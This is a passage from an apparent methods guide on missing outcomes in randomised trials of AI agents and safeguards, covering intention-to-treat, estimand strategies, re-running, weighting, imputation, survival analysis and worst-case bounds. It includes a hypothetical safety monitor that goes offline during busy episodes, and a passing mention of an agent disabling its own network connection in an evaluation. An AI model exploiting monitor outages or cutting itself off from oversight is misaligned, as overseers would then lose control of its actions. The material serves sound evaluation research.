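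The effect of assignment is often the useful one, because a company can put the ask-first instruction in every prompt but cannot make every agent obey it. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) makes the same point about AI tools, which some people with access never use. Hernán and colleagues object to calling the resulting dilution of the effect a bias, because the estimate is still correct for the effect of assignment.

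The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators and companies agree common standards, lists three requirements for intention-to-treat analysis in its *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), known as E9(R1). The analysis should include all relevant participants, keep them in the groups to which they were randomised, and use outcomes collected from them whether or not they stuck to the treatment. Trials often don't collect all these outcomes. According to *Incorporating estimands into meta-analyses of clinical trials* (2025), many trials that reported intention-to-treat analyses no longer followed participants after an event such as stopping treatment.

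### Known denominators, unknown numerators

Intention-to-treat determines which arm a unit belongs to, but it does not supply a missing outcome. In the ask-first trial, it sets both denominators at 1,000. The effect on the harm rate is then

(120 + h₁) / 1,000 − (180 + h₀) / 1,000

where h₁ is the number of harmful episodes among the 200 missing from the ask-first arm and h₀ is the number among the 100 missing from the control arm. Nothing in the intention-to-treat rule reveals h₁ or h₀. An analyst who deletes the 300 missing episodes and keeps the rest in their assigned arms has computed a complete-case estimate, even if the paper calls it intention-to-treat.

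The size of this problem depends on the trial's design. The National Research Council warns that a trial cannot support an intention-to-treat estimate if it stops collecting outcomes from participants once they leave treatment.

### A monitor that goes offline

A hypothetical trial of a monitor, a second model that reads an agent's commands and blocks harmful ones, shows what can go wrong when analysts depart from intention-to-treat. Every outcome is known. In each arm, 200 of the 1,000 episodes are busy, meaning they contain enough commands to overload the monitor's server. The monitor halves harm in quiet episodes but is offline throughout the busy ones.

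| | Control arm | Monitored arm |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful busy episodes | 120 of 200 (60%) | 120 of 200 (60%) |
| Harmful quiet episodes | 80 of 800 (10%) | 40 of 800 (5%) |
| All harmful episodes | 200 of 1,000 (20%) | 160 of 1,000 (16%) |

The intention-to-treat effect is a fall of 4 percentage points. It describes the monitor as it actually ran, outages included.

A per-protocol analysis keeps only units that received their assigned treatment. Here it would drop the 200 offline episodes and compare 5% with 20%, a fall of 15 points. Most of that fall comes from removing busy episodes from only one arm. Moving the offline episodes into the control arm, on the grounds that they ran without a monitor, would increase the bias. The control rate would rise to 320 in 1,200, or 26.7%, and the apparent fall would grow to almost 22 points.

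An analyst who wants to know how well the monitor works when it is online can estimate the effect among compliers, the units that receive the treatment if assigned to it and not otherwise. If assignment changes nothing when the monitor is offline, then

intention-to-treat effect = share of compliers × effect among compliers

The quiet episodes are the compliers and make up 80% of the total, so the effect among them is −4 / 0.8, or −5 percentage points. This matches the fall from 10% to 5% in the table. The formula would fail if the prompt told agents about the monitor, because they might then behave better even during an outage. The formula also uses the intention-to-treat effect, so any bias from missing outcomes in that effect carries over into the result. Kelly and colleagues recommend intention-to-treat as the main analysis of an AI trial and the complier effect as a sensitivity check.

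Hernán and colleagues point out that the per-protocol effect is the effect if everybody had followed the protocol, though it is often mistaken for the effect among those who did. In this trial, it is the effect of a monitor that never goes offline. If such a monitor also halved harm in busy episodes, the effect would be a fall of 10 points, but no busy episode ran with a working monitor, so the data cannot confirm this. The per-protocol analysis gave 15 points, which is wrong for all three effects.

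Whether an outage breaks the protocol depends on what the protocol says. Hernán and colleagues give the example of a drug trial whose protocol tells patients to stop treatment after a serious side effect. A patient who stops for that reason has followed the protocol, but one who stops because they dislike the doctor has not. Similarly, a protocol could let the agent continue unmonitored after thirty seconds without a reply, or require it to wait. An agent that continued unmonitored after thirty seconds would comply with the first protocol but not the second.

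Oversight can also vary within an episode. In *Knowing When to Intervene*, Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned each tool call that an agent proposed either to be reviewed or to run directly. Under intention-to-treat, a call assigned to review should stay in the review group even if the reviewer never responds.

This design can answer several questions with the same data. Sawarni and colleagues give the example of a customer-service agent that proposes to cancel an order. They distinguish the effect of reviewing that call when later reviews remain random from its effect when no later call is reviewed. They also define the effect of a policy that reviews every cancellation, compared with no reviews. Since a review can change how many calls follow, they group calls only by information from before the random draw. A crash in such a trial would lose the outcome for every randomised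 call in the episode, because those calls share one final outcome.

### Five ways to handle later events

ICH uses the term "intercurrent event" for something that happens after treatment starts and affects what an outcome means or whether it exists. E9(R1) describes five strategies for dealing with such events. Applied to an AI trial, they look like this:

| Strategy | Timeout | Crash | Refusal | Human dropout |
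|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy | Grade whatever the agent left | Restart the agent, as its owner would, and grade the final result | Let the user ask again and grade the final result | Survey people even after they stop using the chatbot |
| Composite | Score as an unfinished task | Score as a failed task | Score as safe, or as unhelpful | Score leaving as failure |
| Hypothetical | Estimate the result with no time limit | Estimate the result on a stable machine | Estimate what the agent would have done had it agreed | Estimate the result had the person stayed |
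| While on treatment | Count harm up to the limit | Count harm up to the crash | Count harm up to the refusal | Use answers from before the person left |
| Principal stratum | Compare episodes that would finish in either arm | Compare episodes that would survive in either arm | Compare requests the agent would accept in either arm | Compare people who would stay in either arm |

The **treatment policy** strategy estimates the effect of adopting an intervention under ordinary conditions, counting restarts, repeated requests and abandoned chatbots as part of ordinary use. The outcome must still exist after such an event, so ICH rules the strategy out for deaths. The experimenter must also keep collecting data after the event. Otherwise, the analyst may be tempted to assume that the lost outcomes resemble the observed ones, which ICH says is often implausible.

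The **composite** strategy measures how often the unit reaches a result that we count as good. It requires no assumption about unseen outcomes, but the score must make sense. ICH suggests that death may deserve a different score from stopping a drug because of side effects. In an agent trial, refusing to make a payment and crashing halfway through it both leave the task undone, but the crash may also leave the accounts in disorder.

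The **hypothetical** strategy estimates what would have happened without the event. The experimenter has to say how the event would have been avoided, because "without a timeout" could mean a longer limit, a faster agent or a shorter task. Hernán and colleagues criticise hypotheticals that could never occur in practice, such as patients continuing a drug despite serious side effects. Agent trials have an advantage, because an experimenter can often create the hypothetical condition by extending the time limit or adding memory. It is harder to create one in which a cautious agent does not refuse or a bored volunteer does not leave.

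The **while on treatment** strategy considers only what happened before the event. Hernán and colleagues argue that this describes how to handle data but does not define an effect. In a medical example from the National Research Council, a highly toxic drug that works fast but soon becomes intolerable can look as good as a harmless one that works slowly, if outcomes are measured only while patients take the drug. A safeguard that ends episodes early has a similar advantage. ICH therefore advises reporting how long units lasted in each arm.

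The **principal stratum** strategy estimates the effect on units that would avoid the event in either arm. For missing outcomes, this is the always-observed group. Hernán and colleagues object that nobody can identify the group in advance, so a doctor cannot choose to treat only its members. The objection is weaker for agents because an experimenter can run a task many times in both arms, although an episode that finishes once may time out on the next attempt.

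A trial can use different strategies for different events. A plan for the ask-first trial might be to restart crashed agents and grade the final result, count the harm done before the time limit in runs that time out, and score refusals as harmless.

ICH treats withdrawal from the study as a source of missing data rather than an intercurrent event, although an intercurrent event may have come first. Recording the reason for withdrawal helps identify such events. ICH suggests that a patient recorded as "lost to follow-up", for example, may have stopped because the treatment was not working. If that reason is recorded, the chosen strategy can cover the event.

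### Choosing the rule before the first run

The ask-first trial shows how much the choice matters. Among episodes with no harm logged, 30 timed out in the control arm and 130 in the ask-first arm. This example excludes the 70 episodes each arm lost to other causes, which leaves 930 in each arm. For the hypothetical strategy, suppose 40% of the timed-out episodes would have turned harmful without a limit.

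| Outcome | Control arm | Ask-first arm | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful before the limit (while on treatment) | 180 (19.4%) | 120 (12.9%) | −6.5 |
| Harmful or unfinished (composite) | 210 (22.6%) | 250 (26.9%) | +4.3 |
| Harmful if there were no limit (hypothetical) | 192 (20.6%) | 172 (18.5%) | −2.2 |

The 6.5-point fall and the 4.3-point rise are both statistically significant at the 5% level, but the 2.2-point fall is not. An analyst who saw the results before choosing a rule could report a success, a failure or no clear effect, and could defend each choice. Even an honest analyst who expects the instruction to work may treat a timeout as harmless because the agent was waiting for permission.

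The choice of estimand also determines what data the experimenter needs. A treatment policy analysis of crashes requires a harness that restarts agents. A while-on-treatment analysis requires logs with the time of each action. An analysis that includes people who quit the chatbot requires money to survey them. The National Research Council therefore wants the estimand settled before the protocol is final. An experimenter who changes it later may need files from crashed sandboxes that the harness has already deleted.

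Experimenters can use pilot episodes to learn which events to expect, provided they leave those episodes out of the results. For trials with people, Kelly and colleagues recommend defining protocol violations in advance, with examples, and letting reviewers blinded to arm decide doubtful cases. They consider flexible exclusion rules a major cause of false positives. Some events will still be unexpected, and a rule for handling them is more credible if it is chosen before anyone sees the results by arm. ICH asks trial reports to state whether each analysis was planned, added while the analysts were still blinded, or added later.

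### The Active Site trial

A laboratory trial by the research nonprofit Active Site used two of ICH's strategies and a per-protocol analysis. It tested whether language models help novices with laboratory work relevant to making a virus. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to have internet access plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with safety classifiers switched off, and the other 76 to have internet access alone.

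Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no protocols and no help from staff. The five tasks were measuring tiny volumes with a pipette, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus that cannot replicate on its own, and measuring RNA. Assessors who did not know which arm each participant was in judged the results. The main outcome was success at all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA (molecular cloning) and producing the virus.

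Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) achieved this, compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the trial could not rule out a substantial effect in either direction. Hong and colleagues had planned for rates of 40.4% and 18.8%. According to Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the result surprised many experts, who had expected the models to help more.

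Twenty-five people left early or attended fewer than 35 sessions, 13 from the language-model arm and 12 from the internet arm. Two of the 13 withdrew within 48 hours without using a model. The main analysis kept all 25 in their assigned arms. It also kept four people in the internet arm who admitted using AI tools, and excluding them did not change any conclusion.

Hong and colleagues write that they treated the 25 as non-completers, which could suggest that they scored every one of them as a failure on every task. Their success rates for the full set and the per-protocol set imply otherwise:

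| Task | Successes with models (of 77) | Successes with internet only (of 76) | Outside the per-protocol set, models (of 13) | Outside the per-protocol set, internet only (of 12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | 63 | 59 | 9 | 7 |
| Cell culture | 53 | 42 | 2 | 2 |
| Molecular cloning | 12 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| Virus production | 14 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| RNA measurement | 8 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| All three core tasks | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

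People who passed a task still counted as having passed it even if they later left or missed too many sessions. Of the 25, 16 passed micropipetting and 4 passed cell culture. The other 21 counted as failures on cell culture.

Those 21 failures are observed outcomes if the question is whether participants grew the cells during the trial. Participants could work only in the study's laboratory, so those who left without growing the cells are known not to have grown them within the trial. Hong and colleagues call their approach a treatment policy strategy. Here it produces the same scores as a composite outcome that counts leaving before success as a failure. But if the question is whether these people would have succeeded with full attendance, their outcomes are missing.

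For the time people took to succeed, Hong and colleagues used a hypothetical strategy instead. They treated people who left as censored, meaning that their later progress was unknown. This approach usually assumes that those people would have gone on to succeed at the same rate as those still working. In this analysis, people with language models succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner (P = 0.02). If people tended to leave because they were struggling, the assumption overstates how quickly people in both arms would have succeeded, and the error in the comparison depends on who left each arm.

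#### Full-set and per-protocol results

Cell culture showed the clearest difference between the arms:

| Analysis | With models | Internet only | Difference (points) | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone randomised | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 42 of 76 (55.3%) | 13.6 | 0.059 |
| Per-protocol set | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 17.2 | 0.025 |

The per-protocol p-value is below the usual threshold of 0.05, even though the analysis includes fewer people. The people it excludes had low success rates, 15% in the language-model arm and 17% in the internet arm, so including them had narrowed the difference between the arms.

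Hong and colleagues describe the per-protocol set as a way to estimate the effect under ideal adherence, but this works only if the 64 people left in each arm are comparable. Their prior biology experience was reassuringly similar, averaging 4.6 and 4.3 on a 30-point scale, but they may still have differed in persistence. Access to a model might have led some people to continue who would have given up with only the internet, and the people left in the model arm would then be less determined on average.

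The change in P also deserves little weight. Both values come from one-sided tests, which can detect only a benefit from the models. Hong and colleagues also did not correct for testing several tasks, and neither value meets the threshold of 0.005 that Kelly and colleagues recommend for new claims about AI's effects.

Hong and colleagues' main analysis is more credible because they set its rules before unblinding. They registered the trial before it began and the statistical plan after it started. After the laboratory work ended, they lowered the amount of virus required for success to a fifth of the original level because participants had received only small volumes of a necessary material. The analysts were still blinded, so they could not tell which arm the change would favour.

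### When failure scores understate risk

Counting dropouts as failures has the same drawback as counting crashed runs as failures. It is a cautious assumption when the claim is that language models help students learn laboratory skills, but not when the claim is that language models add little risk.

Suppose that the same share d of each arm leaves without succeeding. If p₁ and p₀ are the success rates among those who stay, with and without a model, then

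difference with dropouts scored as failures = (1 − d) × (p₁ − p₀)

The measured difference shrinks as more people leave, but the ratio p₁ / p₀ does not change because the factor 1 − d cancels out. The cell-culture results come close to this pattern. Adding back the 25 people outside the per-protocol set lowers the difference from 17.2 to 13.6 points, while the ratio falls only from 1.28 to 1.25.

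Unequal dropout can also distort the ratio. Suppose a model doubles the success rate from 30% to 60% among people who persist. If a random 40 of 100 people leave the model arm and 10 of 100 leave the control arm, all before succeeding, then counting them as failures gives success rates of 36% and 27%, and the model appears to raise success by only a third.

In drug trials that aim to show a new drug is not much worse than an existing one, patients who stop taking either drug can make the two look more alike than they are. ICH therefore cautions that analysing everyone as randomised is generally not conservative in these trials. The same problem applies to trials meant to show that a model adds little danger.

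Paid volunteers may also miss sessions or drop out for reasons, such as a summer job, that might not stop someone determined to cause harm. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of worst-case risk, though mainly because models, tools and users' skills will improve. Because so few people completed the core tasks, four more successes among the 13 participants outside the per-protocol set would have doubled the language-model arm's success rate.

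A trial about risk could instead define its main outcome as whether participants would have succeeded if they had all attended every session. This outcome would be closer to the threat, but the analyst would have to estimate what the people who left would have achieved.

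## Re-running, weighting and imputation

To get a single estimate from a trial with missing outcomes, an analyst has to assume something about those outcomes. The common methods differ mainly in what they assume. In trials with agents, unlike in trials with people, the experimenter can also run a failed episode again.

### Re-running failed episodes

Suppose a harness repeats an episode until it completes, and every attempt has the same chances. Let q be the chance that an attempt fails to complete. The final result is harmful if the first attempt completes with harm, or if the first fails and the second completes with harm, and so on:

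P(final result harmful) = P(Y = 1, R = 1) × (1 + q + q² + …)

The series in brackets adds up to 1 / (1 − q), and 1 − q is P(R = 1), so

P(final result harmful) = P(Y = 1, R = 1) / P(R = 1) = P(Y = 1 | R = 1)

Re-running estimates the harm rate among gradeable attempts, as the first attempts already do. It therefore reproduces the complete-case estimate with more data and the same bias.

For example, suppose the intervention arm runs one task 1,000 times and 20% of the runs would be harmful if all of them completed. Half of the harmful runs crash, compared with 10% of the harmless ones. At first, 100 harmful and 720 harmless runs complete, a harm rate of 12.2%. Re-running the other 180 until they complete adds about 22 harmful runs and 158 harmless ones, so the rate stays at 12.2%. If no control runs crashed, an intervention with no effect on harm would appear to reduce it by almost 8 percentage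 points. The results would also show 1,000 graded runs in each arm and no attrition.

In a trial with many tasks, re-running preserves the planned mix of tasks, because a long task that often crashes still ends up with a result. The remaining bias comes from differences between crashed and completed runs of the same task.

One such difference is length. DeepSeek's technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) calls it "mathematically incorrect" to restart interrupted responses from scratch, because short responses are more likely to finish before an interruption. Grabowski's *A lesson about retries, hidden in the DeepSeek-V4 paper* tested this on 100,000 pieces of writing that a DeepSeek model produced from a single prompt. Simulated interruptions at random moments stopped about 10% of all responses but 31% of the novel chapters, the longest form. Replacing the interrupted responses with new ones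 reduced the number of novel chapters from 11,499 to 8,919 and the average length by 19%. The formula above predicts about 8,800 chapters (11,499 × 0.69 / 0.90).

Re-running can also raise a score. In *HippoCamp* (2026), a benchmark for agents on personal computers, evaluators re-run timeouts, empty answers and unreadable output, but not wrong answers, which count as failures. If an agent is right in 50% of runs, wrong in 30% and times out in 20%, re-running the timeouts until they finish raises its score to 62.5%.

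*Handling Errors*, part of the manual for the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software Inspect, warns of this risk and advises checking afterwards whether retried samples have significantly different results from the rest. This check can miss the problem entirely. In the example with 1,000 runs of one task, the harm rate is 12.2% both among runs that completed at once and among those that needed a retry. Counting the failed attempts in each arm would be more informative, and Inspect keeps the errors that led to each retry.

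Re-running is sound when the failure had nothing to do with how the episode was going. A failure before the agent starts meets this condition. A power cut midway through may not, even if it happens at random, because it is more likely to interrupt long episodes. The experimenter can solve this by re-running every episode assigned to the affected machine, including those that had already finished.

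Some evaluations have written rules for when to re-run an episode. *InfraBench* (2026), which tests agents on jobs such as removing a crashed machine from a database cluster, retries failures that occur during setup. It grades whatever happens after the agent starts work, so an agent that disables its own network connection is graded on that run. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) re-runs an episode on a clean account if the test setup, rather than the agent, decided the outcome. In a trial, whoever makes that judgement should not know which arm the episode belongs to.

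*From Evidence to Action* (2026), a study of tool-using agents, describes a more limited policy. The harness retried temporary connection errors a set number of times but never automatically repeated a consequential action. Repeating one in a payment task, for example, could mean paying twice. In one set of tests, 2,062 of 2,073 episodes received a score. The researchers did not count the other 11 as refusals or as successful inaction.

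### Resuming an episode or extending its limit

DeepSeek saves each token as the model produces it and continues from the saved text after an interruption. If the system is fully deterministic, restarting with the same random seed also works, because it reproduces the same response. Both methods give the experimenter the outcome of the interrupted run, whereas sampling a new response would favour short runs.

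An agent's files and past actions must also survive an interruption. DeepSeek's sandboxes log every command with its result, and the system afterwards replays the recorded results without executing the commands again. Resuming does not help if the cause of the crash remains. For example, an episode that ran out of memory will probably run out again.

Buchanan and colleagues raised the time limit on Terminal-Bench until few timeouts remained. Raising the limit also recovers missing outcomes, but it changes the estimand to the effect under the longer limit, which both arms must then use.

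### Three assumptions about missing outcomes

If the experimenter cannot recover an outcome, the analyst has to reason about why it is missing. Let X stand for what the experimenter has recorded about an episode, such as the length of its task. Statisticians distinguish three situations within an arm:

| Name | Chance that the outcome is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing completely at random | Unrelated to X and Y | A disk fault destroys random records |
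| Missing at random | Related to X, but not to Y among units with the same X | The grader's software often fails on the logs of long tasks, whether or not they contain harm |
| Missing not at random | Related to Y even among units with the same X | Deleting a system directory crashes the sandbox |

The names are confusing because outcomes that are "missing at random" can be missing for systematic reasons. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for trial protocols, calls the terminology "convoluted". *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* (Seaman, Galati and colleagues, 2013) found that statisticians had used the term inconsistently.

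Observed data can show that outcomes are not missing completely at random, for example if long tasks go missing more often than short ones. But they cannot confirm that outcomes are missing at random. *Addressing missing data in randomized clinical trials* (Cornelisz, Cuijpers and colleagues, 2020) therefore advises analysts to assume that outcomes are missing not at random and to report bounds instead of a single estimate.

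### Weighting

Inverse probability weighting relies on outcomes being missing at random. Each graded episode counts for more if episodes like it often went missing. For an arm with n assigned episodes, the weighted mean is

(1 / n) × Σ RᵢYᵢ / π(Xᵢ)

where Σ means "add up over the arm's episodes" and π(x) is the chance that the arm's episodes with X = x are gradeable. If 70% of long episodes are gradeable, each one counts as 1 / 0.7, or 1.43 episodes. It stands for itself and for 0.43 of a missing one. The method works if graded and missing episodes with the same X have the same average outcome, which follows from the assumption.

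Suppose half of the tasks in the ask-first trial are long, and the results divide like this:

| | Control, short | Control, long | Ask-first, short | Ask-first, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Gradeable | 450 | 450 | 450 | 350 |
| Harmful | 45 (10%) | 135 (30%) | 36 (8%) | 84 (24%) |
| Weight | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.43 |
| Harmful after weighting | 50 | 150 | 40 | 120 |

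The weighted harm rates are 200 in 1,000 for the control arm and 160 in 1,000 for the ask-first arm, a reduction of 4 percentage points. The complete-case estimate was larger, at 5 points, because the ask-first arm had lost more of its long, risky tasks.

The analyst can get the same answer by comparing the arms separately for each task length. The fall is 2 points for short tasks and 6 for long ones, which averages to 4. *Sensitivity to missing not at random dropout in clinical trials* notes that a complete-case analysis is unbiased if its model is correct and outcomes are missing at random given the variables in that model.

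Song points out that such methods also require overlap, meaning that every kind of unit has some chance of being observed. If the ask-first arm finished none of its long tasks, weighting could not make up for the missing outcomes. If it finished 5 of 500, each of the 5 would count as 100 episodes, and a single harmful one would add 10 percentage points to the arm's harm rate.

### Imputation

Imputation fills in the missing outcomes with predictions. In the ask-first arm, the analyst would expect 8% of the 50 missing short episodes and 24% of the 150 missing long ones to be harmful. That adds 40 harmful episodes (4 short and 36 long) to the 120 observed, for a total of 160, the same as with weighting.

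*Comparison of parametric versus machine-learning multiple imputation in clinical trials* explains that filling in missing data once and then treating the guesses as observations overstates the precision of the result. Here, doing so would give the ask-first harm rate a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points, compared with about 1.3 from the 800 graded episodes alone.

Multiple imputation corrects this by repeating the process:

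1. Draw a plausible harm rate for each task length, allowing for chance error in the observed rate.
2. Fill in each missing outcome at random using that rate.
3. Estimate the effect from the completed data.
4. Repeat these steps M times, for example 50, and average the M estimates.

The variance of the final estimate is W + (1 + 1/M) × B, where W is the average variance within the M completed datasets and B is the variance of the estimates between them. B reflects the uncertainty about the missing outcomes only to the extent that the imputation model is right. Cornelisz and colleagues warn that multiple imputation can be as biased as a complete-case analysis, or more so.

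*Allowing for missing outcome data and incomplete uptake of randomised interventions* recommends sensitivity analysis because every method for missing data relies on assumptions that nobody can fully test. In the ask-first trial, an analyst could keep the control arm's imputed values and calculate how many of the other arm's 200 missing episodes would have to be harmful for the effect to vanish. The answer is 80, or 40%, which is twice the imputed rate.

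### Variables logged after assignment

Variables from an agent's log, such as the number of commands the agent ran and whether it tried to delete anything, may predict missing outcomes much better than task length does. An analyst can use these variables to model missingness within each arm but should not use them as ordinary controls when comparing arms, because the intervention can change them.

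Suppose an instruction makes agents less likely to issue a delete command. In the control arm, 400 of 1,000 episodes contain a delete command, compared with 240 of 1,000 in the intervention arm. In both arms, half of the episodes with a delete command are harmful and no others are, so the instruction lowers the harm rate from 20% to 12%. If the analyst controls for delete commands, this effect disappears, because the instruction prevents harm only by making those commands less common. Among episodes with a delete command, the harm rate is 50% in both arms, and among the rest it is zero.

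Now suppose crashes in the intervention arm destroy the outcomes of a random third of the episodes with a delete command, but a separate machine has kept the command logs. The complete-case harm rate in that arm is 80 in 920, or 8.7%. Weighting each graded episode with a delete command by 1.5 restores the 120 harmful episodes and the 12% rate. The analyst can then compare 12% with the control arm's 20% without controlling for anything.

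### Timeouts as censored times to harm

Weighting by task length does not properly handle timeouts. In the ask-first trial, a timed-out episode is missing only if no harm appears in its log, so outcomes are not missing at random even among tasks of the same length.

Survival analysis, which medical statisticians developed for data on how long patients live, uses the time that timed-out episodes ran without harm. Suppose an arm has 100 long episodes. By step 20, harm has occurred in 10, and another 30 have timed out because the model provider's server was slow. Harm occurs in 12 of the remaining 60 by step 40.

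The risk of harm is 10 in 100 up to step 20 and 12 in 60 after it. The chance of no harm in either period is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%, so the estimated harm rate by step 40 is 28%. This is a simple case of the Kaplan–Meier method. Dropping the 30 timeouts would give 22 in 70, or 31%, which is too high because it discards 30 episodes known to have been harmless for 20 steps. Counting them as harmless throughout would give 22%.

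The method assumes that the episodes cut off at step 20 had the same later risk as those that kept running. This is plausible if a slow server stopped them at random. It is less plausible in the ask-first arm if the agents that timed out were waiting for permission, since they may have been the more careful ones. The assumption also fails if harmful actions crash the sandbox before the log records them, because the analysis then treats those harmful episodes as censored.

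Experimenters can sometimes make the assumption of independent censoring true by design. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) studies how many responses a model gives to a prompt before an unsafe one appears. It sets the limit on the number of responses so that, for a given prompt, the limit is independent of when the unsafe response would appear. In an agent trial, the experimenter could do the same by giving each episode a randomly chosen step limit.

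If every episode has the same step limit, survival methods can't show what would happen beyond it. Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, gave agents 20 chances to take a small reward or keep waiting for a larger one, and counted taking the small reward as a failure. They ran 84,540 episodes and treated agents that never took it as censored at step 20. Almost no episode ended early for any other reason, so their survival curve is essentially the share of agents still waiting at each step, and it can't show how many would have taken the small reward by step 40.

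### Refusals as competing events

After a timeout, any later harm goes unobserved, whereas a refusal that ends the episode prevents later harm. *A causal framework for classical statistical estimands in failure time settings* (2018) defines a competing event as one that makes the event of interest impossible. Such a refusal is therefore a competing event, and so is finishing the task without harm, since the agent then has nothing left to do.

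Suppose the 30 episodes that stopped by step 20 had ended in refusals instead of timeouts. The harm rate by step 40 is then simply 22%, because all 100 outcomes are known. If some episodes also time out, the analyst can estimate the cumulative incidence, which is the chance that harm happens by a given step:

cumulative incidence of harm = Σ (chance of still running before step t) × (risk of harm at step t)

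In the example, 60% of episodes are still running after step 20, so the sum over the two periods is 10% + 60% × 20% = 22%. Treating the refusals as censored would give 28%. *Pitfalls and perils of survival analysis under incorrect assumptions* describes the same overestimate in studies of COVID-19 deaths that treat deaths from other causes as censoring.

The 28% figure would estimate how often these agents would do harm if they could not refuse. It is correct only if the agents that refused would have been as likely to do harm as those that carried on. *Competing risks data in clinical oncology* describes this assumption as untestable. It is doubtful for agents, since they probably refuse the most suspicious requests.

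Comparing cumulative incidence between arms gives an intervention's total effect, including any harm it prevents by causing refusals. Comparing the hypothetical rates gives a direct effect, which excludes harm prevented through refusals. Comparing the risk of harm at a particular step generally gives neither. If the intervention prevents early harm in dangerous episodes, those episodes are still running later in its arm, while the matching control episodes have already ended in harm.

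*Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (Jiang, Fang and Yu, 2026) applied the same approach to maths problems, treating correct and incorrect answers as competing events and responses that reached the 4,096-token cap as censored. In one example, a small Qwen model was asked for the least odd prime factor of 2019⁸ + 1. One response gave the correct answer, 97, after 1,478 tokens, another gave 353 after 3,032, and a third was still calculating at the cap.

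Accuracy among finished responses depends heavily on the token cap. For these three responses, it would be 100% with a cap of 2,000 tokens and 50% with a cap of 4,000, even though the responses are the same. Jiang and colleagues instead estimate the chances of a correct answer, a wrong answer and no answer at every token budget up to the cap. They include unfinished responses, recording that each had given no answer by the cap.

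### Following up a random sample of lost units

An experimenter who can't recover every missing outcome may still be able to recover some, with enough effort. If a random draw determines which missing units get that effort, their outcomes estimate the average for all the missing units in the arm:

average of all = share observed × average of observed + share missing × average of follow-up sample

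Suppose the experimenter draws 50 missing episodes from each arm of the ask-first trial. Engineers start the episodes whose setup failed, resume the timeouts from saved files and read the damaged logs by hand. They find harm in 10 of the 50 control episodes and 15 of the 50 ask-first episodes. The harm rate is 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 20% = 20% in the control arm and 0.8 × 15% + 0.2 × 30% = 18% in the ask-first arm. The estimated fall is 2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 6 points to a rise of about 2. This interval includes the uncertainty about the missing outcomes, and the analyst does not have to assume that the missing outcomes resemble the observed ones.

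Estimates from routine records can be badly wrong if nobody traces a sample of the people who were lost. *Estimated mortality on HIV treatment* (Holmes, Sikazwe and colleagues, 2018) covered 165,464 people receiving HIV treatment in Zambia. Clinics had lost touch with 28,111 of them, and health workers tried to trace a random sample of 2,892 of those lost patients through phone calls and visits. Including what the health workers learned raised estimated two-year mortality from 1.9% to 7.0%.

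However, the health workers could not find out what had happened to a quarter of the sample, so the analysis still relied on an assumption about these patients. Of the patients they traced, 17% had died. The share among all lost patients could have been anywhere from roughly 13%, if none of the untraced patients had died, to 38%, if all of them had. The ask-first trial would have a similar gap. Each arm has 25 crashed episodes with no log, so about 6 of the 50 sampled ask-first episodes and 12 or 13 of the control episodes would probably stay missing.

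*Double sampling for informatively missing data* (2022) requires that every kind of missing unit has a chance of being sampled for follow-up, and that the recorded data are enough to predict which sampled units the follow-up reaches. According to the paper, the second condition is more plausible when the follow-up uses a different method from the original data collection, such as phoning people whose electronic records are incomplete. Restarting crashed episodes in the same sandbox reuses the original method, so it would repeat the original selection.

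Experimenters can also randomly assign some participants to more intensive follow-up from the start. DiNardo, McCrary and Sanbonmatsu (2006) recommend this in *Constructive Proposals for Dealing with Attrition*, and argue that it need cost no more than standard practice. If the average outcome among respondents changes as the response rate rises, the people who are hard to reach differ from the rest. Estimating the average outcome for people whom even intensive follow-up misses still requires a model.

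DiNardo and colleagues tested the idea on Moving to Opportunity, a US trial of housing vouchers whose staff had in effect chosen 30% of participants at random for intensive follow-up. For some outcomes, official records covered everyone, so they could compare estimates from the survey respondents with the full results. The bias from missing responses was small.

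## Worst-case bounds

Worst-case bounds are the smallest and largest effects that the missing outcomes could produce. An analyst can calculate them even without a good assumption about those outcomes.

According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), William Cochran used worst-case bounds for surveys with missing data in 1953, and Charles Manski applied them to causal effects in 1990. Joel Horowitz and Manski adapted them to randomised experiments with missing data in a 2000 paper. *Partial Identification under Stratified Randomization* (Ferman, Siqueira and Possebom, 2026) lists that paper among the core tools for trials with attrition.

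### Filling in the extremes

The method needs an outcome with a known lowest value L and a known highest value U. Suppose a share m of an arm's outcomes is missing and the graded units average A. The missing units cannot average less than L or more than U, so the average for the whole arm lies between

(1 − m) × A + m × L  and  (1 − m) × A + m × U

The effect is smallest if every missing outcome is L in the intervention arm and U in the control arm, and largest if it is the other way round. With the subscript 1 for the intervention arm and 0 for the control arm,

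smallest effect = [(1 − m₁)A₁ + m₁L] − [(1 − m₀)A₀ + m₀U]

largest effect = [(1 − m₁)A₁ + m₁U] − [(1 − m₀)A₀ + m₀L]

Subtracting the first line from the second cancels the graded averages and leaves

width = (m₁ + m₀) × (U − L)

For a yes-or-no outcome, L is 0 and U is 1, so the width of the range is the sum of the two arms' missing rates. If the arms are the same size, that is twice the missing rate of the whole trial. The formula does not include the number of units, so a larger trial with the same missing rates has an equally wide range.

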